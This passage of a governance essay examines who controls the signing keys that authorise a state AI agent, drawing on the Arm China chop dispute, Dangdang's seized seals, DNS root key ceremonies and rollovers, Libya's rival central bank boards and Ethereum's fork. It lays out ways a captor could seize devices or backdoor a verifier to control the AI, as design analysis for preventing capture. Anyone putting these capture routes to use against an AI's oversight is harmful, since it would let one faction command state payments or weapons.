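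An active signing device gives its holder more power over an AI agent than a chop, or company seal, gives over a company. A judge can ask months later who applied the chop and why, whereas a verifier checks the signature and releases the payment at once.

### Arm China's dismissed chief executive

Arm China licenses the technology of the British chip designer Arm to Chinese customers. Arm's owner, the Japanese group SoftBank, sold 51% of Arm China to Chinese investors in 2018. eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO* reports that Arm and the other shareholders voted 7–1 in June 2020 to replace the chief executive, Allen Wu. The board cited conflicts of interest. Wu refused to leave and kept the company's seal, known as a chop.

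The standoff lasted 22 months and prevented the company from making major business changes, according to The Wire China. The standoff also made it harder for Arm to audit Arm China's accounts, which Arm needed to do before going public. Arm China was Arm's largest customer and supplied about 24% of its revenue in the year to March 2023.

Besides holding the chop, Wu was the registered legal representative, the one person whose post alone gives them authority to bind a Chinese company, and he controlled Arm China's websites and social media accounts. On 29 April 2022, Arm (2022) and the other majority shareholders announced that the board had unanimously appointed two co-chief executives. The same day, Arm China's official WeChat account posted a letter rejecting the change, purportedly signed by over 430 staff (International Business Times' *Arm China Opposes Board's Move To Oust CEO*). Wu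 told Yicai Global that the board had never met to discuss the change (*Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On*).

The city of Shenzhen ended the standoff by changing the company's registration. One of the new chief executives, Liu Renchen, became the legal representative in an entry dated 28 April, and the authorities issued a new licence and a new chop. Pan's *SoftBank wins key corporate battle in China by ousting defiant CEO* cites experts who said this showed Wu had lost his legal grounds and political backing. The new managers had still not recovered the old chop. Li's *Arm China Names New Co-CEOs, Ending Two-Year Corporate Battle* (2022) reports their statement in May that Wu was illegally controlling it. They also opened a new social media account as the only official source of company news. A commercial database continued to list Wu as legal representative after the official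 record changed, so anyone who checked only the database would have thought he still held the post.

Wu and companies he controls have challenged the change in Chinese courts since April 2022. According to Arm's annual report for the year to March 2025, Arm China had won every case decided at trial, though some were under appeal.

A rule that took effect in July 2024 should make such standoffs shorter. Under Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the new legal representative signs the application to change the company's registration and attaches its resolution. The article does not require the outgoing representative's signature or mention a seal, although officials can ask for other documents. A ministry should have the same rule for its AI, so that the appointing body's signatures are enough to install a new official without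 the old official's devices, passwords or accounts.

### Dangdang's stolen seals

Li Guoqing, a co-founder of the online bookseller Dangdang, seized the company's seals but did not gain control of it. His estranged wife and co-founder, Peggy Yu, was running the company. On 26 April 2020 Li entered the office with several other people and took dozens of seals, including the official and financial ones. He said a shareholders' meeting two days earlier had elected him chairman and removed Yu.

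Sixth Tone's *Power Grab for Company Seals Lands Co-Founder in Controversy* reports both sides of the dispute. A vice-president said that Yu still owned 52.23% of the company and that no board member had received notice of the meeting. A man believed to be Li said in a recording that he held more than 51%, which would bring the two stakes to more than 100%.

Dangdang declared the seals invalid the same day, along with any contract stamped with them. That night Li put up a stamped notice that any company statement without an official seal was invalid. Under his rule, Dangdang could not cancel the stolen seals, because it no longer had a seal to stamp the cancellation. A suspension key stored elsewhere, like the legislature's in the drone example, would avoid this problem.

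The police closed their investigation of the April seizure on 13 June, concluding that Li had done nothing illegal, according to Pandaily's *Li Guoqing Again Uses Force for Control Over Dangdang, Apprehended by Police*. On 7 July he came back with about 20 people, and Dangdang said they broke open safes and took more company material. Li denied any physical conflict and called it a dispute between two large shareholders. This time the police detained him. A week later Dangdang said it had recovered the seals and files taken in July and fully resumed normal operations, according to Zhang's (2020) *Seals, Files Seized by Founder of 'China's Amazon' Are Restored, Dangdang Says*.

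Wu had the chop, the registration and day-to-day control of his company, while Li had only Dangdang's stamps. Dangdang's employees could ignore a stamped notice on the wall because they knew who ran the business, but an AI agent that checked only for a valid seal would have obeyed Li.

Hogan Lovells advises companies to require both the seal and the legal representative's signature. A ministry can similarly require two signatures on every order, one from a device kept by the office and one from the current official. When an official is dismissed, the ministry revokes their certificate, so they can't issue a valid order even if they keep the office device. The ministry also needs a spare office device, or the dismissed official could block the successor's orders by refusing to return the first one.

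### The Great Seal in 1811 and 1643

British monarchs have long approved their most important documents with the Great Seal, which a senior minister keeps. By the end of 1810 George III was too ill to rule. Parliament wanted to make his son regent, but that required an Act, and the king was in no condition to assent to one.

According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the two Houses resolved that they themselves should decide how assent could be given. They directed the Lord Chancellor, who kept the seal, to put it on a document naming commissioners to assent on the king's behalf. The king would normally have signed such a document himself. The Houses had already voted to use the seal this way in January, to open Parliament. Hansard's *Resolution Respecting Letters Patent for Opening the Parliament* records that the Commons adopted the text one evening and learned the next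 day that a clerical error had made the key sentence nonsense.

On 5 February 1811 the commissioners declared the royal assent to the Regency Bill. History Today's *The Regency Period Begins* calls the method "an obvious dodge". Both Houses had at least debated and voted on it openly, and the country needed a working government. But the wax seal looked the same as it would have if the king had approved the document, so a chancellor acting for a small faction could have produced an equally convincing one.

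Parliament had faced the opposite problem in the civil war, when the keeper of the Great Seal, Edward Littleton, sent it to Charles I at York in May 1642 and then followed it. This left Parliament in Westminster unable to authenticate official documents. The Commons wanted to replace the seal, but the Lords held back for months, partly because counterfeiting it was treason. In November 1643 the two Houses put a new seal into use, gave it to six commissioners, and declared void anything the king had sealed since the old one left London. England then had two Great Seals until 1646, when Parliament captured the king's and had it broken up.

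In 1811 the seal was used on behalf of a person who could not act, while in 1643 Parliament replaced a seal it had lost. An AI system needs different protections against each situation. The custodian of an incapacitated minister's device must not be able to sign for the minister, so a deputy should have a separate key and sign in their own name. An institution that loses a device must be able to get a new key accepted. Parliament needed only officials and courts willing to honour its new seal, but a modern parliament would also need the cooperation of whoever controls the verifier's trust anchors.

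### The presidential autopen

An autopen is a machine that holds a real pen and reproduces a stored signature. In July 2005 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that a president may sign a bill by directing a subordinate to affix the president's signature, for example with an autopen. The office relied on an old common-law rule that a person has signed a document if someone else writes their name on it at their direction. It added that the president cannot delegate the decision to approve the bill. In May 2011 Barack Obama became the first president known to sign a bill this way, when he was in France and a surveillance law was about to expire.

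In March 2025 Donald Trump declared that pardons Joe Biden had issued were void because, he said, Biden's staff had signed them by autopen without his knowledge. Trump ordered an investigation in June. In October the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee reported that aides had hidden Biden's decline and kept poor records of his decisions, and argued that autopen actions without proof of his approval were invalid. In late November Trump said he was cancelling every document Biden had signed by autopen. He put these at about 92% of the total but gave no evidence.

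Biden said he had made every decision himself and used the autopen because there were so many warrants to sign. Democrats on the committee said its witnesses had not shown that anyone acted without his approval. The form of the signature matters even less for pardons than for bills, because the Constitution does not prescribe one. A federal appeals court said in 2024 that a pardon need not be in writing.

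The 2005 opinion leaves the narrower question of whether Biden made the decisions himself. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that he had approved the criteria for some large groups of pardons and commutations but not each name. When officials later made small changes to the lists, staff ran the final versions through the autopen without asking him again. The aide in charge of the machine asked for written confirmation of his spoken decisions, but it came from other aides. The night before he left office, his chief of staff sent an email approving the use of the autopen for a last set of pardons.

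Trump's critics have the stronger legal argument, because a president can lawfully delegate the act of signing and nobody has produced an order that Biden is known to have opposed. But the complaint about records is reasonable, because if a signature alone is enough, whoever runs the signing machine can make decisions for the president. Yet voiding every order that lacks a record would let a new government challenge almost anything its predecessor did.

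When orders go to an AI, the official should confirm the exact text of each one on a personal device, and the verifier should keep that confirmation with the order. An official who approves a category, such as all flood repairs under €50,000, should sign the rule itself, and the log should list the payments that staff or software selected under it. This creates a record before anyone disputes the decision, and the record doesn't depend on an aide's account of what the official said.

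### How the DNS root key ceremonies work

The best-known custody procedure for a digital key protects the root of the internet's naming system (DNS). Computers use the root's public key to check that an address record is genuine. ICANN keeps copies of the private key in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. About four times a year, it holds a ceremony at one of the sites to sign the keys that Verisign will use for day-to-day signing in a later quarter.

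Outside volunteers from the internet community take part. Seven are assigned to each site as crypto officers, and any three of the seven can activate the HSM there. Another seven people each hold a share of the key that decrypts the backups, and any five of them could restore the root key if both sites lost it. A ceremony follows a published script:

1. Staff and officers enter a guarded room, through doors that no single employee can open alone.
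2. Different employees open two safes. One contains the HSMs and a laptop, and the other contains locked boxes with the credentials that activate the HSMs.
3. Each officer unlocks a box and checks that the number on the tamper-evident bag inside matches the record of the last ceremony.
4. Staff start the laptop, which has no hard disk or network connection, from read-only software that participants can check.
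5. Three officers' credentials activate the HSM. A Verisign representative confirms the fingerprint of the keys that it is about to sign.
6. Staff switch off the HSM and seal everything in new bags, and the participants sign the log.

ICANN streams the ceremony online and publishes the recording and logs. The root key is active for only part of a day, unlike the keys at DigiNotar that were always active.

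Routine signing needs three of seven officers and recovery needs five of seven holders, so signing is easier to arrange. If each person independently had a 10% chance of missing a given date, too few would come about 0.02% of the time for signing and about 2.6% of the time for recovery. The higher threshold makes the backups harder to steal, and the greater risk of delay is reasonable because recovery can usually wait for another date.

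In February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. ICANN postponed the ceremony while a locksmith drilled the safe open, and held it on 16 February, four days late. The signatures were for the quarter that began in April, so the delay did no harm. The same delay would have been far more serious if ICANN had scheduled the ceremony for the last week of March.

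Two months later the pandemic stopped most officers from travelling, so several sent the keys to their boxes to ICANN by courier and watched remotely while a small staff performed the ceremony. ICANN signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three, so that it could delay the next ceremony. For that one ceremony, ICANN's employees had everything they needed to use the root key without an outsider in the room.

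Both events show how much the arrangement depends on who holds the devices and credentials. The officers carry keys to boxes, but the boxes, the credentials and the HSMs all stay in ICANN's buildings. Anyone who controlled a building for a day could probably drill open the boxes and activate the key without the officers. The bags, cameras and outside witnesses would reveal this soon afterwards, but that would be too late for a key that can order an immediate attack. Officers for that kind of key should take their credentials away with them.

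### A custody checklist for keys that command an AI

A full ceremony suits a root key that its holders use a few times a year. An official who signs orders every day needs something quicker, but most of these rules still apply.

1. **Make an inventory.** Record the serial number, location and custodian of every device, activation card, PIN and backup. Someone who holds none of them should make unannounced checks against the list.

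2. **Separate the device from whatever activates it.** Give them to people who do not answer to the same manager, and store them in different buildings. For a root key, no landlord, guard company or police force should control a building that holds enough parts to sign.

3. **Record every removal and use.** A second person should countersign when the custodian takes a device out of storage, and the custodian should not be able to edit the record of what the device signed.

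4. **Limit each activation.** A device that signs ten orders a second could sign 288,000 in an eight-hour day. Set it to switch off after one order, or after a small batch that the official has read on a separate screen.

5. **Cancel authority before asking for the device back.** On the day an official leaves, revoke the personal certificate first and collect the hardware afterwards. Cancel the official's accounts and website passwords at the same time, because Wu used Arm China's official channels to dispute his removal.

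6. **Keep a replacement ready.** Store a spare office device at a second site, under different managers, with its certificate already prepared but inactive. The spare should need the appointing body's approval before it works, or it becomes one more device for a captor to seize.

7. **Plan for illness.** Name a deputy with a separate key and narrower powers, and decide who must certify that the official cannot act. Nobody should know the official's PIN "for emergencies".

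8. **Sign early.** Let d be the longest time that staff have needed in a drill to open a jammed safe, replace a device or bring in absent holders. Schedule each routine signing at least 2d before the old signatures expire, so that one failed attempt leaves time for another. Replacing the root key itself takes much longer and needs its own schedule.

9. **Invite witnesses.** Film every use of the root key, and let people from the other branches of government attend. If publishing the film would expose secret orders, give copies to at least two institutions that the custodian does not control.

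10. **Rehearse a refusal.** Once a year, have a custodian lock the door, keep the device and insist on still being in charge. Measure how long the ministry takes to make that device useless and get a genuine order through with the spare.

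## Passing root keys to a successor

A ministry can make a dismissed official's device useless by revoking its certificate, but there is no higher key to revoke or replace a root key. How a state should change its root key depends on whether the same authority is replacing an old key, a lawful successor is taking office, or two rivals both claim the office. Routine replacements usually require the current holder's signature, which gives the holder a veto. That veto is dangerous if the holder has lost an election or is fighting a rival.

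### How ICANN replaces the DNS root key

ICANN has replaced the DNS root key twice, in 2018 and 2026. The verifiers are programs called validating resolvers, which look up internet addresses for users and check the signatures on the answers. *Rolling the root key* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, explains that the old key has to sign the new one, as in The Update Framework. The current replacement has four steps.

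1. **Publish the new key early.** ICANN generated the key at a ceremony in April 2024. On 11 January 2025 it added the key to the root's published list of keys, which carried the old key's signature.
2. **Let verifiers learn it.** A resolver that follows the standard procedure accepts the new key only after seeing it in validly signed lists for 30 days. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, from the part of ICANN that manages the key, gives 10 February 2025 as the date when resolvers should have begun to trust it.
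3. **Switch signing.** On 11 October 2026 ICANN began publishing the list with the new key's signature. Resolvers can keep a stored copy of the old list for two days, so failures appear gradually.
4. **Withdraw the old key.** ICANN plans to mark it as revoked on 11 January 2027, and resolvers should then remove it. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff will delete the private key on 29 April.

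The 30-day wait stops someone who has stolen the old key from immediately adding a key of their own. It gives ICANN time to notice, but resolvers would accept the thief's key after 30 days if nobody intervened.

### The postponed change of 2018

ICANN had planned its first replacement of the root key for 11 October 2017. Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*, reconstructed what happened from root server records and tests on thousands of networks. After the 30-day wait, about 8% of the resolvers that had recently begun to report which keys they trusted still did not report the new one, and that share was not falling. Planners had estimated that, in the worst case, 13% of internet users would lose access to websites. ICANN postponed the change two weeks before the planned date.

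Much of the alarming data turned out to come from one company. By early 2018 an even larger share of reports showed only the old key, and many came from addresses that sent almost no other traffic. The researchers traced these reports to a VPN provider's app that had the old key built in. The company released corrected versions, and the share fell back to about 8% by the middle of the year. ICANN went ahead with the key change on 11 October 2018, a year late.

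Müller and colleagues monitored 35,719 resolvers during the switch. At some point afterwards, 970 that had worked correctly began to reject valid answers, and 747 stopped checking signatures. Some of these failures may have had other causes, but 359 were more clearly linked to the key change, and operators seem to have fixed 218 of those within an hour. About 1% of the test locations had no working resolver, usually for an hour or less. An outage at the Irish provider EIR was probably the most visible failure.

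For a state AI, the 747 resolvers that stopped checking signatures are more worrying than the 970 that rejected valid answers. A payment agent that rejects every order delays payments, but if its administrator turned off the check to get payments moving, it would accept orders from anyone. A ministry should therefore build its verifiers so that no local administrator can turn off the check, and have staff ready to make urgent payments by hand.

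Withdrawing the old key caused trouble too. Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019) reports that after the change, requests for the root's keys rose to 75 times their previous level. They made up about 7% of all traffic at Verisign's root servers until ICANN removed the revoked key from the root's list of keys in March 2019.

### The change of October 2026

ICANN meant to replace the key about every five years, but the second replacement came eight years after the first. The pandemic interrupted ICANN's key ceremonies, and then its hardware security modules reached the end of their supported life. Slides from an ICANN talk, hosted by NOG.fi, show that the hardware problem led ICANN to abandon a key it had generated in 2023 and make another in 2024.

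Measurements of readiness differed widely. In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports had adopted the new key. In April, APNIC had tested users through online advertisements and could confirm trust in the new key for fewer than 20% of those behind validating resolvers. APNIC doubted this result because the test relied on an error message that often makes a user's computer try another resolver. When it added another check, 12% clearly trusted the new key, 7% clearly did not, and most of the rest gave no usable result.

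Four days after the switch, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. The notice does not include the number of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption in the first two days, but relayed a report of undelivered email on servers running older versions of Ubuntu.

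*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes an owner's test of a year-old ASUS router running the maker's latest software, released that August. The software contained only the old key, although the new one had been public for 21 months. The router loaded Reddit's main page but rejected the addresses of its images, so the fault looked like an ordinary website problem.

A ministry has a large advantage over ICANN here because it can list its own verifiers. It should require each one to prove that it has stored the new key, and count any that doesn't respond as having failed.

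### Handing the key to a lawful successor

ICANN could postpone its key change for a year because the same organisation held both keys. An elected government cannot wait like that, and a defeated government could use a figure like the 8% as an excuse to keep the old key. The date of a political handover should therefore be fixed, and any verifier that is not ready by then should stop acting on orders until somebody repairs it.

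The new key has to be published early enough for every verifier to learn it. Let w be the waiting period before a verifier accepts a new key, o the longest time that any verifier spends offline, and r the time that staff need to find and repair the ones that failed. The new key must then appear at least P days before the handover:

P = w + o + r

With a wait of 30 days, up to 45 days offline and 45 days for repairs, P is 120 days. In many countries, the winner is still unknown 120 days before a new government takes office, and so cannot supply the key. The election commission and the courts could instead generate one together, in sealed HSMs, for whoever wins. They would hand over the devices when the government takes office, and the new holders would immediately replace the credentials that activate them.

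A timetable for an election 45 days before the handover might look like this.

| Day | What happens | What the old key can do | What the new key can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| −120 | The commission and courts generate the new key, and the old holders sign its announcement | Everything except cancel the new key | Nothing |
| −90 | Verifiers that have been online throughout accept the new key as a standby | The same | Nothing |
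| −45 | Voters choose a government, and staff begin to repair every verifier that has not confirmed the new key | The same | Nothing |
| −7 | The custodians sign a test order that moves no money | The same | Sign test orders |
| 0 | The new government takes office and receives the devices | Sign nothing new, though its existing certificates for civil servants still work | Everything |
| +30 | Verifiers reject everything that depends on the old key | Nothing | Everything |
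| +60 | Witnesses watch the old holders destroy their devices | Nothing | Everything |

The overlap from day 0 to day 30 lets civil servants keep working while the new holders reissue the civil servants' certificates. Ministers' certificates should expire on day 0. Verifiers should ignore any certificate from the outgoing holders that first appeared in the public log after day 0, so that the outgoing holders can't backdate certificates for their allies.

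The old holders might refuse to sign the announcement on day −120, so the commission and the courts need a succession key whose only power is to introduce a new root key after the same 30-day wait. Verifiers would store its public half from the time the system began. If four of its five holders must sign, any four of them form a minimal capturing group, and the state should choose all five as carefully as it chooses the root key holders. A refusal would come to light four months before the transfer and before anyone had voted, while the courts still had time to act.

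The change should happen automatically on day 0, without any action by the old holders. From day −120 until day 30, each update to the verifier should also need the commission's signature, because an incumbent who controls the updates could otherwise install a version that ignores the date. Later, the new government can use ICANN's four steps to move to a key that it generated itself.

### Libya's two central bank boards

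A timetable for handing over root keys helps only if everyone agrees who the successor is. In August 2024 two boards claimed to run the Central Bank of Libya, which receives the country's oil income and funds the rival governments in its east and west. TRT Afrika's *Libya’s powerful central bank governor al-Kabir sacked* (2024) reports that the Presidential Council in Tripoli dismissed the governor, Sadiq al-Kabir, late on 18 August and named Mohamed al-Shukri in his place. Kabir had held the post since 2011. Creamer Media's *Libya central bank showdown risks spiralling into wider crisis* (2024) reports that his dismissal appeared to breach the 2015 agreement on which foreign governments based their dealings with Libya's factions.

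According to Realnews' *Libya’s central bank resumes operations amid division over governor*, an unknown group kidnapped the central bank's IT manager, and the bank halted all operations until the manager returned.

Shukri then rejected the appointment. Menas Associates' *Escalating CBL crisis disrupts Libya's financial stability* (2024) reports that on 26 August a deputy governor, Abdelfattah Ghaffar, took over the headquarters, backed by armed forces allied to the Tripoli government. The eastern authorities responded by shutting down oil fields, and S&P Global (2024) estimated that output had halved to 591,000 barrels a day.

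Ghaffar's board held the building but could not at first move money. On 28 August it publicly asked Kabir to surrender the transfer codes. Kabir still controlled the bank's website and used it to tell commercial banks to ignore people "impersonating" its board. The National's *How Libya's unfolding central bank feud could escalate tension* (2024) quotes claims that only Kabir had the access code for the whole system, and that militias were abducting bank employees' relatives to force the employees to work.

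Control of the codes did not protect Kabir for long. On 2 September Ghaffar's board announced that business was back to normal, and Al Majalla's *Banks not bullets* cited a report that the board now had the codes for the SWIFT messaging network. Ten days later, Kabir acknowledged to Reuters from Istanbul that the new board controlled payments inside Libya, but said that more than 30 foreign institutions had suspended all transactions with the central bank (*Libya still cut off from foreign banks, ousted central banker says*, 2024). He had an interest in saying so, though Al Majalla also thought that normal foreign ties were unlikely without an internationally agreed settlement.

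The foreign banks had great influence because Libya's oil revenue arrived in dollars through an account in New York. On 26 September, representatives of the rival legislatures signed a UN-brokered agreement to appoint a new governor, Naji Issa, instead of either claimant. Oil production resumed in early October.

Because Ghaffar's board held the building and had the staff, it got domestic payments working within about a week, either by obtaining Kabir's codes or by finding a way around them. It had no comparable way to make foreign banks accept its orders. A payment agent's verifier is like the bank's domestic system, since whoever holds the building and its engineers may eventually get it running for themselves. If the ministry's own bank also checks who is entitled to give orders, a captor must persuade or capture that bank too.

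### Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England

The Bank of England faced a similar dispute over Venezuelan gold worth nearly $2 billion. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, declared himself interim president, arguing that Nicolás Maduro's re-election had been a sham. Britain recognised Guaidó the following month. Maduro still controlled the country and its central bank, but Guaidó appointed a rival board for the bank. Both boards claimed the right to instruct the Bank of England.

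The English Court of Appeal thought the British statement might mean that Britain recognised Guaidó as the lawful president but accepted that Maduro held the office in practice. The UK Supreme Court rejected this in December 2021. It held that judges must treat the executive's statement about who is head of state as conclusive, and that the statement in favour of Guaidó ruled out implied recognition of Maduro.

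The ruling did not release the gold. Venezuela's highest court had annulled Guaidó's appointments, and the Supreme Court sent the question of whether to recognise those rulings back to a lower court. In July 2022 the High Court declined to recognise them, which favoured Guaidó's board. But at the end of that year, the Venezuelan opposition voted to dissolve his interim government. Britain still refused to recognise Maduro, so no president it recognised could direct the central bank.

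The gold was still in London when US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026 and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. His removal did not give the new leadership in Caracas any right to the gold, because under the 2021 ruling the courts would first ask whether Britain recognised Rodríguez's government.

The British approach offers certainty, because a judge or a bank can ask the Foreign Office. It also lets a foreign minister decide who commands an asset without examining the other country's constitution. The Bank of England could leave the gold in a vault for years with little harm, but an agent that pays hospitals or soldiers could not wait that long.

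### Three rules for rival claimants

Suppose a president loses an election, calls it fraudulent and refuses to leave. The president's certificate is valid under the old root key, while the winner has a valid one under the new key. Both send orders to the agent that runs the state's payments. Verifying the signatures doesn't establish whom the agent should obey, so the designer has to choose a rule beforehand.

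An agent could **obey the last undisputed holder** of the keys, which favours the incumbent. In Libya the agent would have kept obeying Kabir until the settlement, 39 days after the decree. That might have been the better outcome, because his dismissal was probably unlawful and an agent that obeyed Ghaffar would have rewarded an armed takeover. But the same rule would let the defeated president keep control of the treasury by disputing the result.

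**The AI obeys whoever an outside body recognises.** This rule favours the claimant with the best connections to that body. It can remove an incumbent who refuses to go, but the body could capture the root keys by itself unless several independent members must sign. Foreign recognition is also often divided, as when Russia and China continued to support Maduro after Britain had recognised Guaidó. A domestic body avoids foreign control, but its own membership may be part of the dispute, as with Poland's tribunal.

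**Carry out only agreed minimal functions.** The agent would continue essential payments and refuse anything new unless both claimants signed it. Write M for the essential orders and A₁ and A₂ for the orders that each claimant approves. The agent may then carry out:

A = M ∪ (A₁ ∩ A₂)

Here M might include pensions, hospital supplies and salaries, paid to the same people and in the same amounts as in the last undisputed month. Without that limit, the incumbent could add thousands of armed supporters to the payroll. The rule still helps whoever controls the army and the buildings, because the soldiers keep getting paid during the dispute. It also helps someone with a weak claim, who could paralyse a legitimate government by starting a dispute.

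| Rule | Incumbent who refuses to leave | Challenger who won lawfully | Challenger with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last undisputed holder | Keeps full control | Gets nothing until the incumbent concedes | Gets nothing |
| Outside recognition | Loses control if the body recognises the winner | Gains control if the body agrees | Gains control if the body is captured or mistaken |
| Minimal functions | Keeps routine payments but cannot order new ones | Can block new orders but not give them | Can block new orders until someone rejects the claim |

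The date can help distinguish a coup against a lawful incumbent from an incumbent's refusal to leave, though no single rule handles both. Until a fixed term ends, the agent should obey the last undisputed holder unless the body that can dismiss the holder has signed a removal by the required procedure. After the term ends, the agent should carry out only minimal functions until the election commission and the courts use the succession key to confirm a winner. In the example, the defeated president would lose the power to order new spending on the last day of the term and could not regain it by prolonging the dispute.

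A false claimant should not be able to trigger the restrictions alone. The verifier could ignore any claim that lacks a certificate from the commission or a court, so a candidate who merely declared victory would not affect payments. The restrictions also should not expire after a set period, because whoever would then gain control could wait them out. They should end only when the succession key's holders confirm a winner or both claimants sign a settlement, as Libya's rival legislatures eventually did.

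An incumbent who anticipated this might try to extend the term. The verifier should therefore store the end date when the term begins, and accept a later date only if the succession key's holders sign it.

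## Judging whether any arrangement removes the last point of capture

The holders of the succession key can decide who governs and when a term ends, so somebody has to choose and watch them too. The same worry applies to every safeguard.

### The regress argument

1. The AI carries out an order only after some check accepts it.
2. Every check depends on a checker, meaning a party who performs it or can change how it works.
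3. Somebody can capture any checker.
4. A captured checker does harm unless another checker, whom the captor does not control, notices and corrects it.
5. The number of checkers is finite.
6. Therefore at least one checker has nobody to correct it, and whoever captures that checker controls the AI.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion. The checkers could form a circle in which each corrects the next, so that none is last. Premise 3 also applies only to checkers taken one at a time. Even if somebody could capture any one of nine judges, it does not follow that anyone could capture all nine at once.

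We can still draw the weaker conclusion that every AI that can act on orders has at least one minimal capturing group, though that group could be a single clerk or most of a country's judges, engineers and bankers. Suppose all the parties on the designer's list, N, work for the captor. Together they control everything that decides whether an order passes, so N is a capturing group. We can then remove members one at a time, as long as those who remain still form a capturing group. Because N is finite, this must stop at a minimal capturing group.

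Premise 2 has exceptions, because some limits need no checker once they are in place. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) mentions parking lots with devices that slash the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. A patrol drone without a weapon cannot shoot anyone, whoever signs the order, and a payment agent whose account holds €10 million cannot lose €50 million. Somebody could still arm the drone or top up the account, but that takes a separate act, which other people may notice.

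### Who fills the seats behind a threshold

Requiring k of n signatures does not remove the last point of capture, because somebody still appoints the key holders and writes k into the verifier. A state can add a second board to appoint the holders, but this mainly delays capture. If each board has five seats with staggered five-year terms, a president who appoints the upper board needs about three years to control it, and that board then needs about three more to control the lower one. Six years is longer than most presidential terms, but the delay lasts only if nobody can enlarge the boards or dismiss their members.

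A second board doesn't protect against whoever wrote the verifier, because a backdoor like the one in Ken Thompson's compiler would bypass both boards.

### Guardians who watch each other

Hurwicz began with the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. If every guard needs another guard, the supply of guards soon runs out. Hurwicz replied that three guards could be enough. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2.

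He attached the condition that watching a guard must actually make the guard honest. This condition is demanding under his own theory, which distinguishes the moves the rules allow from all the moves a player could make, including illegal ones. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. But he noted that a normally law-abiding player may gain nothing by staying honest if everyone else is cheating.

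Suppose a guard would gain g by letting a theft through, and would pay a penalty F if caught, which happens with probability q. Honesty pays when:

q × F > g

Suppose the gain from a theft, g, is €1 million and the penalty, F, is €5 million. An honest watcher catches half of all thefts, so the expected penalty is €2.5 million and the guard stays honest. A watcher who shares in the thefts exposes only 5% of them, so the expected penalty falls to €250,000 and stealing is profitable. The circle can therefore settle with all three guards honest or all three corrupt, and adding a fourth guard would not change that.

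Expectations may determine which state the guards end up in. In *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, Myerson (2009) proposed an alternative theory of enforcement that allows for focal points, which are outcomes people settle on because each expects the others to.

Hurwicz suggested several forces that could keep guardians honest. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", refuse to be corrupt and have enough power or respect to discourage corruption in others. Where elections are free, voters can act as the top-level guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption. He also suggested that ambition can help, and described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials organised a sting that also advanced their own careers. He didn't name the agency, so the story shows only how ambition could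 help. His counterexample was Prohibition, which he said the United States never effectively enforced.

For the payment agent, the circle might consist of the finance ministry, the audit office and a court. Each needs its own copy of the logs and the power to suspend the key of the institution it watches. Their leaders should have separate careers, so that officials gain more by exposing wrongdoing at the institution they watch than by covering it up. The circle fails if one party can appoint the officials at all three institutions, because they may then expect each other to stay silent.

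### Leaving a captured root: Ethereum in 2016

People can also abandon a root they no longer trust. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021) calls the attack one of the largest digital heists in the history of cryptocurrency.

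Nobody had the authority to return the money. Fortune (2016) reports that a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to take it back by similar means and partly succeeded. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the rules that splits the ledger unless everyone adopts it. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could make this decision, and asked the community what it wanted.

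The fork on 20 July moved about 12 million ether into a program from which the fund's investors could recover their money. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, lists the rescuers' holdings among the sources, though Fortune describes all of the ether as coming from the hackers' accounts. About 85% of miners, who add entries to the ledger, switched to the new version.

Some of the others kept the original ledger running. Four days later, CoinDesk's *Ethereum Hard Fork Creates Competing Currencies* (2016) reported that the fork had inadvertently created a second currency. The dissenters' declaration, published by Ethereum Classic, defended a ledger free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference". The foundation put its resources behind the fork, citing a vote among ether holders and the new version's adoption. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) added that the foundation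 had never opposed others using the code to run their own blockchains.

The dissenters could leave with the ledger they wanted, despite losing the argument, because anyone could copy the ledger and the software without permission. The foundation still had more influence than Wilcke's statement suggests, because developers had built the fork into Geth, a program many participants used, and the foundation's support helped determine which version kept the Ethereum name.

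Few people could leave a state's AI in this way. A pensioner cannot choose a different pension agent, and a protester cannot escape a patrol drone by trusting another key. A dissenting group that copied the verifier would still have no copy of the treasury. People who owned ether before the fork held coins on both ledgers afterward, but the ministry can spend each euro only once.

Institutions have more realistic exits. A bank can stop accepting the agent's instructions, as foreign banks did with Libya's central bank, and a province can return to human staff if it has kept any. Even a powerful government may find leaving slow. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes how the US military kept using Claude during its strikes on Iran in March, after the government had banned it, because the model was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. Each institution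 should therefore practise working without the agent for a week, because one that cannot do so has no real exit.

### Authority that rests on shared practice

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered another way to end the regress in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A lawyer can trace the validity of a by-law to a statute, and of the statute to parliament, but the chain has to end somewhere. Hart argued that it ends at a "rule of recognition", the test that officials actually use to identify the law. This rule exists because judges and other officials follow it and criticise colleagues who don't, and it is itself neither valid nor invalid.

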